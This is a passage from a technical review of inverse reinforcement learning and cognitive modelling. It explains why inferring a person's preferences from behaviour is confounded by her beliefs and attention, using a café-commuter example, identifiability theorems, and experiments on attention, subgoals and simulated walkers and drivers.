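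*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes, warns of the same problem in practice. If a model omits part of the situation, the reward it learns can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

Some applications work without resolving this ambiguity. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a system that only has to imitate someone does not need to identify her true motives. Rawat and Rust describe a route-recommendation model, trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It can do this without establishing whether drivers avoid a particular road because they dislike it or because they have never noticed it. But an assistant that has to decide whether to tell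 someone about the road does need to determine which explanation is right.

### Why simplicity does not separate goals from planning flaws

The second observer allowed for exactly one flaw in the commuter's planning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who does not know in advance what the flaws might be. A "planner" in this paper is whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all her biases and gaps in knowledge. Planning with a construal is one example. The observer knows the policy π and has to find a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

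A planner maps rewards to behaviour, and it can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour for every one. Even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward. This matters for an assistant that acts on its best guess about the reward, because whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

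Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, does not settle what the commuter wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They give three explanations that are about as short as possible. In the first, the commuter wants nothing and her planner always produces her usual routine. In the second, she earns a point for every action she takes, and her planner always picks the action with the largest immediate reward. In the third, she loses a point for each of those actions, and her planner always picks the action with the smallest immediate reward.

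All three explanations are absurd, but they are close to the simplest possible. If a planner and reward fit the commuter's behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces her policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each absurd explanation comes close to this minimum because it consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. A realistic explanation would probably need many more details. For example, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

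Even if the observer could exclude the absurd explanations, they could not use simplicity to tell whether the commuter likes coffee. Reversing both the sign of the true reward and the planner's response to reward leaves her actions unchanged. The new program describes a commuter who hates coffee and reliably fails to avoid it, and it is hardly any longer than the original. Watching her in new places doesn't help either, because this commuter also picks A in the other part of town.

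The argument is powerful because anything can count as a planner. The second observer in the café example reached 97 per cent by assuming softmax choice and considering only two possible beliefs about the gate. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot establish. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

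In the framework of *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), the analyst explicitly chooses which parts of the planner to fix and fits the rest to the person's behaviour. The fitted parts can include the person's beliefs about what her actions lead to. Any beliefs inferred this way depend on what the analyst fixed.

An observer could also take assumptions from value-guided construal, but they could be misleading here. Suppose the observer expects the commuter to leave out the gate only as often as the theory predicts, with α = 1 and a mental cost of one point. If she prefers A, representing the gate is worth 6 points, so the observer expects her to leave it out less than 1 per cent of the time. After she goes to B, the observer gives "she prefers A" a probability of only 0.9 per cent, which rises to only 33 per cent after she picks A in the other part of town.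 The theory's prediction does not apply to this commuter because she never knew that the gate was open.

### What happens when the observer assumes the wrong transition function

Standard IRL fixes the entire planner, including the transition function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate examined how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the fixed planner is wrong. They proved that an observer with the wrong transition function is not guaranteed to infer a reward with the right optimal policies. They conceded that this was a strict standard, and supposed that a nearly correct transition function would give a nearly correct reward.

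Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), finds that the guarantee fails in that case too. It measures the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. At 0.5 the rewards are close to orthogonal, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the other. If the observer's transition function differs at all from the person's, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This result holds for softmax choice, perfectly optimal choice and most other sensible models of behaviour.

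A commuter who doesn't know that the courtyard gate is open believes that pushing it won't let her in. The reward for entering that way could be 100 or −100 without affecting anything she does, so her behaviour contains no information about it. In the real street, where pushing the gate does let her in, the difference between those rewards would matter greatly.

Small errors about a person's beliefs can have large effects on the inference because large rewards may cancel out. Suppose the commuter believes there is a 50 per cent chance that B has run out of milk, and the observer puts the chance at 51 per cent. Suppose also that going to B gains her 1,000 points if the milk has run out and loses her 1,000 if it has not. These rewards average to zero under her own belief, so they don't affect her choice, but they average to 20 points under the observer's estimate. The observer would therefore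 expect someone with this reward to almost always go to B, and would rule out her actual reward after seeing her choose A.

Nobody has rewards like that, which limits what the theorem implies about real people. The theorem concerns what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might remove such cases, as long as the true reward stays among those allowed. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models caused smaller errors. However, restricting the rewards does not protect an observer whose transition function is badly wrong. The first observer in the café example considered only two ordinary rewards and still chose the wrong one with great confidence.

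Misjudging β, and so how careless a person is, is much less serious than misjudging what she thinks her actions will do. If the commuter goes to B 95 per cent of the time, an observer who thinks that β is 0.5 will conclude that B is 6 points ahead instead of 3, but will still rank the options correctly. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who knows someone's softmax policy can assume any positive value of β, even a wrong one, and still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

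### How large the loss could be

Rane and colleagues give a formula for the possible damage, which they take from Viano and colleagues' *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020). It compares a learner that takes the person's construal T̃ into account with one that assumes she plans with the true T. Each learner derives a policy from her behaviour. The gap between the total rewards that the two policies earn in the real task has an upper limit:

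gap ≤ γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁

|R|max is the size of the largest single reward. The last factor measures the mismatch between T and T̃. For each state and action, one adds up the differences in probability over all possible next states, ignoring their signs, and then takes the largest of these sums. The mismatch is 0 if T and T̃ are the same, and 2 if for some action they agree on no possible outcome.

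With γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the limit is 90 times the mismatch. But any policy's total reward is between −10 and 10 under these settings, so the gap can never exceed 20. The formula therefore adds no information once the mismatch is above about 0.22, which corresponds to moving 11 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. For someone who is certain that an open gate is locked, the mismatch is 2 and the formula gives 180, nine times the largest possible gap.

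| γ | Limit per unit of mismatch | Largest possible gap | Mismatch at which the limit stops being informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 200 | 0.02 |

The table uses |R|max = 1, but the last column would be the same for any other value. When later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones, the formula is informative only if the person's picture of the task is almost perfect.

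Rane and colleagues describe the limit as tight, meaning that the gap is that large in at least one task. The formula does not show that such large gaps are common, which is why the researchers also ran simulations in mazes. The formula also compares how well two policies perform, and two quite different rewards can lead to policies that perform equally well. The conclusion that an observer may badly misjudge the reward therefore needs other support, such as Skalse and Abate's theorem.

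### What makes the inference possible

Economists also estimate preferences from sequences of choices, with dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust show that these models are mathematically nearly the same as IRL with softmax choice. To separate preferences from beliefs, economists usually assume, as the first observer did about the gate, that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This assumption, called rational expectations, lets the researcher estimate those probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known.

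Even if the economist knows a person's beliefs and discount factor, they need a fixed point from which to measure rewards. One solution is to assume the reward of one action in every state and work out the others from it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. For the commuter, the corresponding action might be skipping coffee altogether. If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, but its predictions for new situations may fail.

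Economists do allow for things that the person can see and the researcher cannot, but they usually model these as random shocks to the reward, drawn independently at each choice. This does not fit someone who overlooks the same gate every morning, because the oversight persists from one choice to the next.

When a person's rewards are known, researchers can instead use actions to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. It seems safe to assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The researchers could then infer from each player's serves how the player thought serve direction affected the chance of winning, although they also had to restrict the form these beliefs could take. Reddy and colleagues' method for people steering machines also starts from known goals.

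If the café observer already knew that the commuter prefers A, a single trip to B would raise the probability that she does not know about the gate from 50 to 99.7 per cent. But the known reward has to include everything that matters to her, such as her feelings about the gate. Knowing only her taste in coffee would not help the observer tell whether she is unaware of the gate or dislikes it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, under softmax choice, an observer can identify a person's reward up to a constant by watching her act in two sufficiently different environments, or with the same reward but two different discount factors. These results assume that the observer knows how the person believes each environment works. The other part of town was useful simply because the gate made no difference there.

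A change nearer the station could help to separate ignorance from dislike. If roadworks lengthen the way round to A from 12 steps to 20, a commuter who prefers A but does not know about the gate will go there about once in 60,000 mornings. One who knows about the gate but dislikes it by 9 points will use it to reach A about once in 20 mornings. But a commuter who refuses ever to use the gate will act like the one who does not know about it, whatever the distances are.

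Observers can also combine evidence across people or tasks if they assume that something stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies several imperfect people who share one reward. The observer needs an upper limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behavior, but not a model of why. Each person's actions then rule out some rewards, and adding people can only shrink the set that remains.

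In the café example, the commuter who prefers A loses 6 points by going to B, because A through the gate was worth 7 and B was worth 1. An observer who allows for a loss of up to 6 can conclude only that A is at most 4 points better than B, which is true but not very informative. An observer who assumes she made no mistake wrongly concludes that B is at least 2 points better. Kim and colleagues' method avoids false conclusions only if the limits are right, and it assumes a single known transition function. Banerjee and colleagues' attention-aware inverse planning instead assumes that a driver's habits of attention stay the same from scene to scene.

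The most direct approach is to change what the person knows, for example by telling the commuter that the gate is open. This changes T̃ but not her tastes, whereas varying the distances changes her options. The observer must assume that she believes the news and does not take it as a recommendation.

Even when nobody can intervene, it may be possible to work out which predictions are safe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for AI agents by examining which actions remain possible given what their past behaviour leaves open about their model of the world. Rawat and Rust also report that economists can make some predictions about new situations even when the data do not identify people's preferences and beliefs. If nothing changes at the station, ignorance and dislike both imply that the commuter will go to B 95 per cent of the time, so an observer can predict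 her next trip without choosing between the two explanations. But they give completely different predictions of what she will do if she hears about the gate.

Finally, the observer can use evidence other than actions, as in the maze experiments. If the commuter asks a passer-by whether the gate is open, she must have the gate in mind, whether or not she likes the coffee. But statements need interpreting too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order, so an observer who relies on these accounts must make assumptions about how they relate to what people want.

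## Experiments that read features, categories and subgoals from people's choices

Psychologists routinely estimate what people attend to from their choices, despite the general limits on such inferences. They keep the problem manageable by building tasks from a few features, telling participants what counts as success, and collecting many choices. When everyone has the same known goal, researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to how people represent the task.

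### Attention weights in categorisation

Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model, which he introduced in 1986, describes how people sort things into categories. A person remembers examples of each category and tends to put a new item with the examples it most resembles. How alike two items seem to her depends on which dimensions she attends to. The model gives every item i a position xᵢₘ on each dimension m, and calculates the distance between two items as she perceives it:

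d(i, j) = k (Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The sum runs over the dimensions. The attention weights wₘ are zero or more and add up to one, so attending more to one dimension means attending less to the others. The sensitivity k is higher for someone who tells items apart better. With p = 1, the formula adds up the differences on each dimension, and with p = 2 it gives the straight-line distance.

In the usual version of the model, similarity falls exponentially with distance. S_A(i) is the total similarity of item i to the remembered examples of category A:

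S_A(i) = Σ exp(−d(i, j)), over every example j in A

P(A | i) = b_A S_A(i) / (b_A S_A(i) + b_B S_B(i))

The numbers b_A and b_B allow for a bias towards one of the answers.

Suppose the commuter sorts cafés into places to work and places to meet friends, and remembers one of each. Her work café scores 1 for both size and noise, and her meeting café scores 4 for both. A new café is as small as the work café and as noisy as the meeting café. Let p = 1 and k = 1, with no bias. If she gives size a weight of 0.8 and noise 0.2, the new café is 0.6 from the work café and 2.4 from the meeting café. The similarities are 0.55 and 0.09, so she calls it a place to work 86 per cent of the time. If the weights are swapped, she does so 14 per cent of the time. A weight of zero would leave out a dimension, as a construal leaves out an obstacle.

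A researcher estimates the weights by finding the set that makes the person's answers most probable. The positions of the items can come from a different task. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky estimated the positions of 16 items from the mistakes people made when identifying them, since people tend to confuse items that look alike to them. He then used these positions to predict how people sorted the items in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate, but they depended heavily on letting attention change from task to task. Fixing the positions beforehand makes the test stronger, because he could not adjust them to fit the categorisation data.

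Even so, sensitivity and bias can produce the same answers as attention. The three people in this table sort the first new café identically:

| Person | Weight on size | k | Bias towards "work" | Says "work" for size 1, noise 4 | Says "work" for size 2, noise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1 | None | 86% | 55% |
| Second | 0.65 | 2 | None | 86% | 31% |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 69% |

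Answers about a slightly larger café can distinguish these people's settings, but it takes many of them. If the first person's settings are the true ones, about 24 answers are enough, on average, to favour them over the second person's by 20 to 1, and about 70 to favour them over the third's.

### Learning which dimension matters

In many everyday tasks, nobody tells a person which dimensions are important. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Reinforcement learning in multidimensional environments relies on attention mechanisms* that the brain narrows a problem down to the dimensions that predict reward. It revises this selection through reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. One of their models learns a value for each feature, such as a particular shape, and adds up the values of an option's features.

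*A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* found a gap in the feature model by fitting it to choices between patterns made of pink shapes and white lines. At one stage of the task, new shapes and lines replace the old ones, but the same dimension still matters. At a later stage, the features change again and the other dimension becomes the important one. Many participants had trouble with this second change. The feature model predicted the same number of errors at both stages, since it has to learn every new feature from scratch. People had evidently learned something about whole dimensions, and this showed in their choices only because the task included a stage where that learning caused errors.

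*Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) measured attention directly. On each trial, 25 people chose between three options, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these dimensions mattered in each game. If the target was a wrench, for example, the option with the wrench brought a reward 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A new game with a new target began every 25 trials. Participants learned the target in only about 11 of 25 games.

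The researchers recorded how long people looked at each dimension. They also used brain scans to estimate how strongly people were processing faces, landmarks and tools. They combined the two measures into three attention weights for every trial, and put these into a model of choice:

V = w_face v_face + w_landmark v_landmark + w_tool v_tool

Here v is the value a person has learned for a feature and V is the value of the whole option. After each outcome, every feature of the chosen option changes in value by

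learning rate × w × (reward − V)

Someone who gives tools a weight of 0.8 and faces 0.1 will therefore adjust her opinion of the wrench eight times as much as her opinion of the face shown with it. Leong and colleagues compared this model with one that used equal weights throughout, one that used the measured weights only for choosing, and one that used them only for learning. The full model predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 people. It also did best in the games that people failed to learn, so its success did not depend on people who had already found the right dimension and looked only at that.

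This result shows that measured attention helps to explain choices, but not whether weights estimated from choices alone would have matched the measurements. Earlier studies had inferred attention from choices or from what people reported, and Leong and colleagues presented their measurements as an advance on that practice. Their two measurements correlated only moderately with each other (0.34). Combining them predicted choices better than using either alone, which suggests that each captured part of what people attended to. An estimate from choices therefore can't be checked against a single direct measure of attention.

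*Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* estimated the weights from choices alone, using a similar model. The method needs no eye tracker, but it could produce only one estimate per animal per day, rather than one per trial. The patterns were quite different from those of Leong and colleagues, but the species and the task also differed, so this does not show that either method is wrong.

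Daily estimates would miss most of the changes in the human experiment, where people switched their attention to another dimension about eight times per 25-trial game. They were more likely to switch after several trials without a reward, and less likely when one feature had become clearly more valuable than the rest. An observer who assumes a person's representation stays fixed would average over these changes.

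### Dividing a task into subgoals

People also make tasks easier by splitting them up. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone going from work to the post office, a trip she rarely makes. She might first head for the café she visits every morning, because the rest of the route is easier to plan from there. A subgoal like this can greatly reduce the amount of searching. If there are three ways to go at every junction, a trip of four steps has 81 possible routes, but someone who plans two steps to the café and then two steps onwards considers only 9 + 9 = 18.

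Like value-guided construal, their theory weighs the quality of a plan against the effort of making it. It adds the number of steps in a trip to the time spent searching for the route. The best subgoals are those that make this total lowest on average over all the trips a person might make, so they depend on how she searches. Someone who wandered at random would gain nothing from a subgoal, since she might well reach her destination without passing through it.

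To test the theory, the researchers sampled 30 networks from the 11,117 possible ways of connecting eight places. Each of 806 participants learned one network by making 60 trips in it, seeing only the connections from their current location apart from an occasional look at the whole map. They then answered questions about ten trips, first choosing a place they would visit along the way and later naming the place they would set as a subgoal. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.98 across places. Answers about where they would like to be able to teleport agreed less well with the subgoal answers (0.58).

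The subgoals therefore come mostly from what people said. To test whether they also showed in people's movements, Correa and colleagues looked at trips where the participant had taken one of several equally short routes. The route passed through the place the participant later named as a subgoal 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected from choosing at random among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically reliable but small, so an observer who saw only the route would learn little about the subgoal. The researchers asked about subgoals several minutes after the trips so that naming one would not influence the route, and they think this delay weakened the connection.

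Among the theories that explain why subgoals are useful, the one by Correa and colleagues predicted people's answers best, in a version where the person looks for short routes first and gradually considers longer ones. A simpler measure, betweenness centrality, predicted the answers even better. It measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, and it was also the best predictor of which of several shortest routes people took. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a heuristic for finding good subgoals. They doubt that participants calculated it exactly, because that requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places. The measure and the theory usually favour the same places, so the data are better evidence of which subgoals people use than of how they find them.

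### Automated searches for hidden variables

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote each candidate model by hand, so they could only find a representation they had already thought of. A neural network can instead learn a pattern from the choices. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* to find what the standard models leave out. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, who repeatedly picked one of four options whose rewards drifted over time.

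The best hand-built model combined a running estimate of each option's reward with a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It correctly predicted 60.6 per cent of choices by people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which can carry any information forward from one trial to the next, reached 68.3 per cent, so people's choices followed some pattern that the hand-built model did not capture.

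To locate the fault, Eckstein and colleagues kept the structure of the hand-built model but replaced its equations with small neural networks that could learn any equation. This hybrid reached only 60.8 per cent. No better formula for updating the same few numbers could close the gap, so the fault had to be in the structure. After testing further hybrids, they concluded that a good model needs separate memory variables that keep a richer record of the past than one running estimate per option. They had also generated artificial choices from each model and checked whether they could tell which model had produced them. They generally could, because the simpler models could not reproduce the choices of the more flexible ones.

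Another approach is to make the network so small that a researcher can see what it does. In 2025, *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reported that networks, often with only one to four units, predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than classical models did, across six tasks and eight datasets. Each unit holds a single number, so researchers can plot how it changes after each action and reward. The plots revealed strategies that the usual models lack, including learning rates that depend on the network's current state. When data on each person was limited, the method also used other participants' data and then needed only a few hundred trials per person.

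A third approach produces models as readable computer programs. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes CogFunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the search favours versions that assign higher probability to people's choices. In another system, GeCCo, a language model turns a description of the task directly into candidate models. The 2026 paper adds checks that human modellers would normally carry out, because a program can fit the data and still be an implausible account of how anyone thinks.

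Language models can also write their explanations in ordinary words. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning that led to good predictions of how people choose between gambles. The reasoning came to rely mainly on expected value (the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability) and on people's dislike of risk. Both are reasonable explanations, but an explanation that helps predict a choice may not describe what the person had in mind. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on choices from a simulated decision-maker that maximised expected value. Such simulations allow a stricter test of the explanations because the process behind the choices is known.

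### Centaur and prediction without a stated representation

Centaur (*Nature*, 2025) is a large language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment, it predicts what a participant will do next. It outperformed models psychologists had designed for particular tasks, but its predictions don't identify which features a participant noticed or how she grouped them.

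One critic is Marcel Binz, the Centaur paper's first author. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) class Centaur with the "black-box engines" and offer a much smaller alternative called CORE. They built it from established psychological ideas, such as fading memories and learning from prediction errors, and fitted it to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. CORE has 452,608 adjustable numbers, about a hundred-thousandth of Centaur's total, yet it predicted new participants' choices better in 47 of 62 studies. Over all the test data, the average probability it assigned to the button a person pressed was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for Centaur (geometric means, calculated from the published totals).

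The test participants were new, but CORE had been fitted to the same studies, so the result is little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Binz and Schulz also used CORE to simulate participants and checked for the effects reported in the original experiments. The simulated participants showed 50 of the 67 effects, including 4 of the 6 in planning. CORE has no explicit planning mechanism, and it lacks the knowledge of language and the world that people bring to an experiment.

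CORE is easier to understand than Centaur, although Binz and Schulz write that CORE's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". Some of its internal numbers change in meaningful ways. For example, how long it retains information tends to grow during a game and drop sharply when a new one begins. But such numbers describe the model's memory, not whether a person has noticed a particular object.

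### What the researchers decide in advance

The automated searches are limited to the information that researchers supply. The networks of Eckstein and colleagues could discover new kinds of memory, but their input was always the person's last action and its reward. CORE's input is a transcript of everything that participants were shown or told. This works because an experimenter wrote the instructions and chose the stimuli, but outside the laboratory nobody has a complete list of what a person might be responding to.

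The researchers in these experiments also knew people's goals in advance, so they did not have to infer them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, by contrast, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred both people's rewards and how many steps ahead they planned as they crossed a simulated road or overtook cars. Letting the number of steps vary with the situation raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55 to 65 per cent for pedestrians and from 63 to 72 per cent for drivers. But the method assumes that the reward stays the same however far ahead people plan, and that people perceive the road accurately. A driver who braked late because she overlooked the car in front would therefore seem to have planned only a short way ahead.

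The experiments also require far more choices than an assistant is likely to see. Each participant in the study by Leong and colleagues made 625 choices. A commuter who buys one coffee every working day would take more than two years to make that many, and she could find out about the gate at any point before then.

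## Simulation studies in which the right answer is known

Researchers cannot directly observe what a real commuter wants (her reward) or which parts of the street she has in mind (her construal), so inferences about either are hard to check. In a simulation, they choose the commuter's reward and construal, compute how she would walk, and test whether a method can recover both from the walks alone. They can also generate as many walks as they need, whereas a real commuter provides one a day.

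Rane and colleagues used this approach to infer a walker's reward and construal together. Banerjee and colleagues used it to estimate drivers' habits of attention when the reward is already known.

### Walkers who miss the notches

Rane and colleagues' mazes resemble the notched-block mazes that Ho, Cohen and Griffiths used to study rigid planning. Each maze has a start, a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks measuring three squares by three. The dark blue squares are solid, but the light blue ones are notches that a walker can pass through. A walker who overlooks the difference between the two blues goes around the whole block. On the commuter's route, the blocks would be buildings and the notches would be unlocked gates.

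The researchers simulated four walkers. Two preferred the pink goal and two the yellow one, and only one walker in each pair saw the notches. Each walker went through three mazes. In one, the route to the pink goal was open, but in the other two, blocks enclosed the goal and the only way in was through a notch. The walker who preferred pink but missed the notches therefore reached pink in the open maze and settled for yellow in the others.

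Rane and colleagues compared standard IRL, which assumes that every walker sees the notches, with a joint method that estimates P(R, T̃ | actions) for transition functions T̃ with and without notches. A simplified version, which looks only at the goals a walker reaches, shows why the difference matters. In this version, walkers go to their preferred goal 95 per cent of the time when both seem reachable, and always go to yellow when pink seems out of reach. The table gives the probability of going to pink in the open maze and to yellow in both enclosed ones.

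| Possible walker | Pink in the open maze | Yellow in each enclosed maze | All three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, sees notches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Prefers pink, misses notches | 0.95 | 1 | 0.950 |
| Prefers yellow, sees notches | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Prefers yellow, misses notches | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |

Reward-only IRL uses only the two rows in which the walker sees the notches, so it assigns a probability of 95 per cent to "she prefers yellow". The joint method uses all four rows. With equal priors, it assigns a probability of 91 per cent to "she prefers pink" and 95 per cent to "she misses the notches".

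This result depends on the open maze. With only the two enclosed mazes, the joint method would give "she prefers pink" a probability of about 35 per cent, because a walker who misses the notches in those mazes goes to yellow whatever she prefers. The open maze serves the same purpose as the part of town where both cafés are equally near.

Rane and colleagues' calculation, which used the walkers' full paths, gave the same result. For the walker who prefers pink but misses the notches, the joint method correctly rated pink as the more likely preference, although she had reached it in only one maze out of three. Reward-only IRL assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow. Both methods were right about the other three walkers, so allowing for a second construal caused no errors when the walker saw the maze as it was.

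### What people infer from the same walks

Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people. After watching a replay of a walker's route through each maze, participants answered two true-or-false questions about whether the walker realised she could go through notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow.

| Walker | Reward-only IRL | Joint method | People who inferred the preference correctly |
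|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, sees notches | Pink | Pink | 99% |
| Prefers pink, misses notches | Yellow | Pink | 70% |
| Prefers yellow, sees notches | Yellow | Yellow | 98% |
| Prefers yellow, misses notches | Yellow | Yellow | 98% |

People's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint method and at 0.757 with those of reward-only IRL. Each correlation rests on only four points, one for each walker, so these figures are less informative than they look. Scoring each method's answers in the table as 1 for "pink" and −1 for "yellow" reproduces both correlations to three decimal places. The correlations differ only because of the walker who prefers pink but misses the notches.

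The answers about this walker are better evidence. If people had inferred preferences the way reward-only IRL does, nearly all would have said she preferred yellow. Instead, 70 per cent said pink, compared with 2 per cent for the walker who misses the notches and does prefer yellow. Rane and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant. Still, 30 per cent gave the same wrong answer as reward-only IRL.

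The instructions had told participants that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to a walker who isn't. They also said that walkers always go to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. Participants therefore started with much the same assumptions as the joint method, and one of the questions reminded them of the notches. The experiment shows that most people can work out a walker's preference once they know what she might have overlooked, but not that they would think of the oversight themselves, as someone watching the commuter would have to.

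### Estimating habits of attention

The walkers in these mazes had only two possible construals. Banerjee and colleagues let a driver leave any of the objects around her out of her construal, but they simplify the problem by assuming that the observer knows her rewards. The remaining task, which they call attention-aware inverse planning, is to estimate habits that carry over from one scene to the next, such as a tendency to ignore ice.

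At the start of a trip, the driver draws a construal C, which is a set of objects in the scene s, with probability

P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + Σ λᵢ φᵢ(s, C))

VOR, the value of representation from value-guided construal, is the reward that a plan based on C earns in the real scene, minus one point for each object in C. The second term adds the driver's habits. Each φᵢ measures a feature of the construal, such as how many ice patches it includes, and the weight λᵢ sets how strongly the driver tends to notice or ignore that feature. A weight of −10 for ice takes ten points off a construal for every ice patch in it. If all the weights are zero, the rule is the softmax rule of value-guided construal with α = 1.

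An observer sees the trip but not the construal, so the method adds up the probability of the trip over all the construals the driver might have had:

P(actions | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁) ∏ π_C(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the construals and the product over the moves. s₁ is the starting scene, and π_C is the policy of a driver who plans with only the objects in C. The best estimate of λ is the set of weights that makes all the observed trips most probable.

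For example, suppose that a driver crosses an ice patch 2 per cent of the time when she has it in mind and 80 per cent of the time when she doesn't. If her habits give her a 30 per cent chance of noticing the ice, the probability that she crosses it is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.8, or about 57 per cent. If her habits give her a 90 per cent chance, the probability is about 10 per cent. Seeing her cross the ice once therefore favours the 30 per cent chance over the 90 per cent chance by nearly 6 to 1.

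### Which habits the toy drivers revealed

Banerjee and colleagues first tried the method in DrivingWorld, a small grid in which a car drives towards a goal worth 100 points. The driver loses 1 point for each move straight ahead, 2 for each diagonal move and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points and ends the trip, so the driver also misses out on the 100 points for the goal. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car on ice slips sideways with a probability of 0.4 and may hit something.

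A habit's effect depends on its strength. In one scene, drivers with a weight of −10 for ice drove over the first of two patches but avoided the second. Drivers with a weight of −100 drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars.

For the main test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made five trips in each of 25 scenes. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well across a range of values but was much less accurate for parked cars. The researchers explain that a driver has so much to lose by ignoring a parked car that the value of representing it outweighs her habits.

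A simple case shows how large this effect is. Suppose a cone stands in the driver's path. If she has the cone in mind, she loses 2 points for steering round it and 1 for the mental effort, and if she ignores it, she loses 10. Noticing the cone is therefore worth 7 points. With a weight of −5 for cones, she notices it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a weight of −10, so her driving is strong evidence of her weight.

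If a parked car is in the same place instead, ignoring it loses her 200 points, so noticing it is worth 197. Drivers with weights of −50 and 50 for parked cars both notice it practically every time and drive identically, so the observer could not tell them apart with any amount of data from this scene. Weights of −20 and −40 for cones are also hard to distinguish here, because a driver with either weight almost never notices the cone. The observer needs other scenes, in which more or less is at stake, to narrow the weight down further.

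In the simulation, failing to recover a weight matters little if the weight hardly affects the driving. Real drivers are a harder case because they sometimes hit parked cars they have not noticed. In the example, the observer would need a weight of about −200 to explain such a collision by a habit of attention, which is far outside the range the researchers tested. An observer who considered only weights between −50 and 50 would have to attribute the collision to careless steering.

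### Whether an unusual reward could explain the same driving

Standard IRL might still describe an inattentive driver well enough if some reward produced the same behaviour. For example, a driver who ignores ice might look like one who enjoys driving on it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this possibility in one DrivingWorld scene, with 100 trips by a driver whose weights were −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars.

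They made the task easier for IRL by giving it the true rewards and letting it add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate one for ice patches between cones. The most flexible version also adjusted how random the driver's choices were and how much she discounted later rewards. The best fit was still poor. The original driver used two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver used the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

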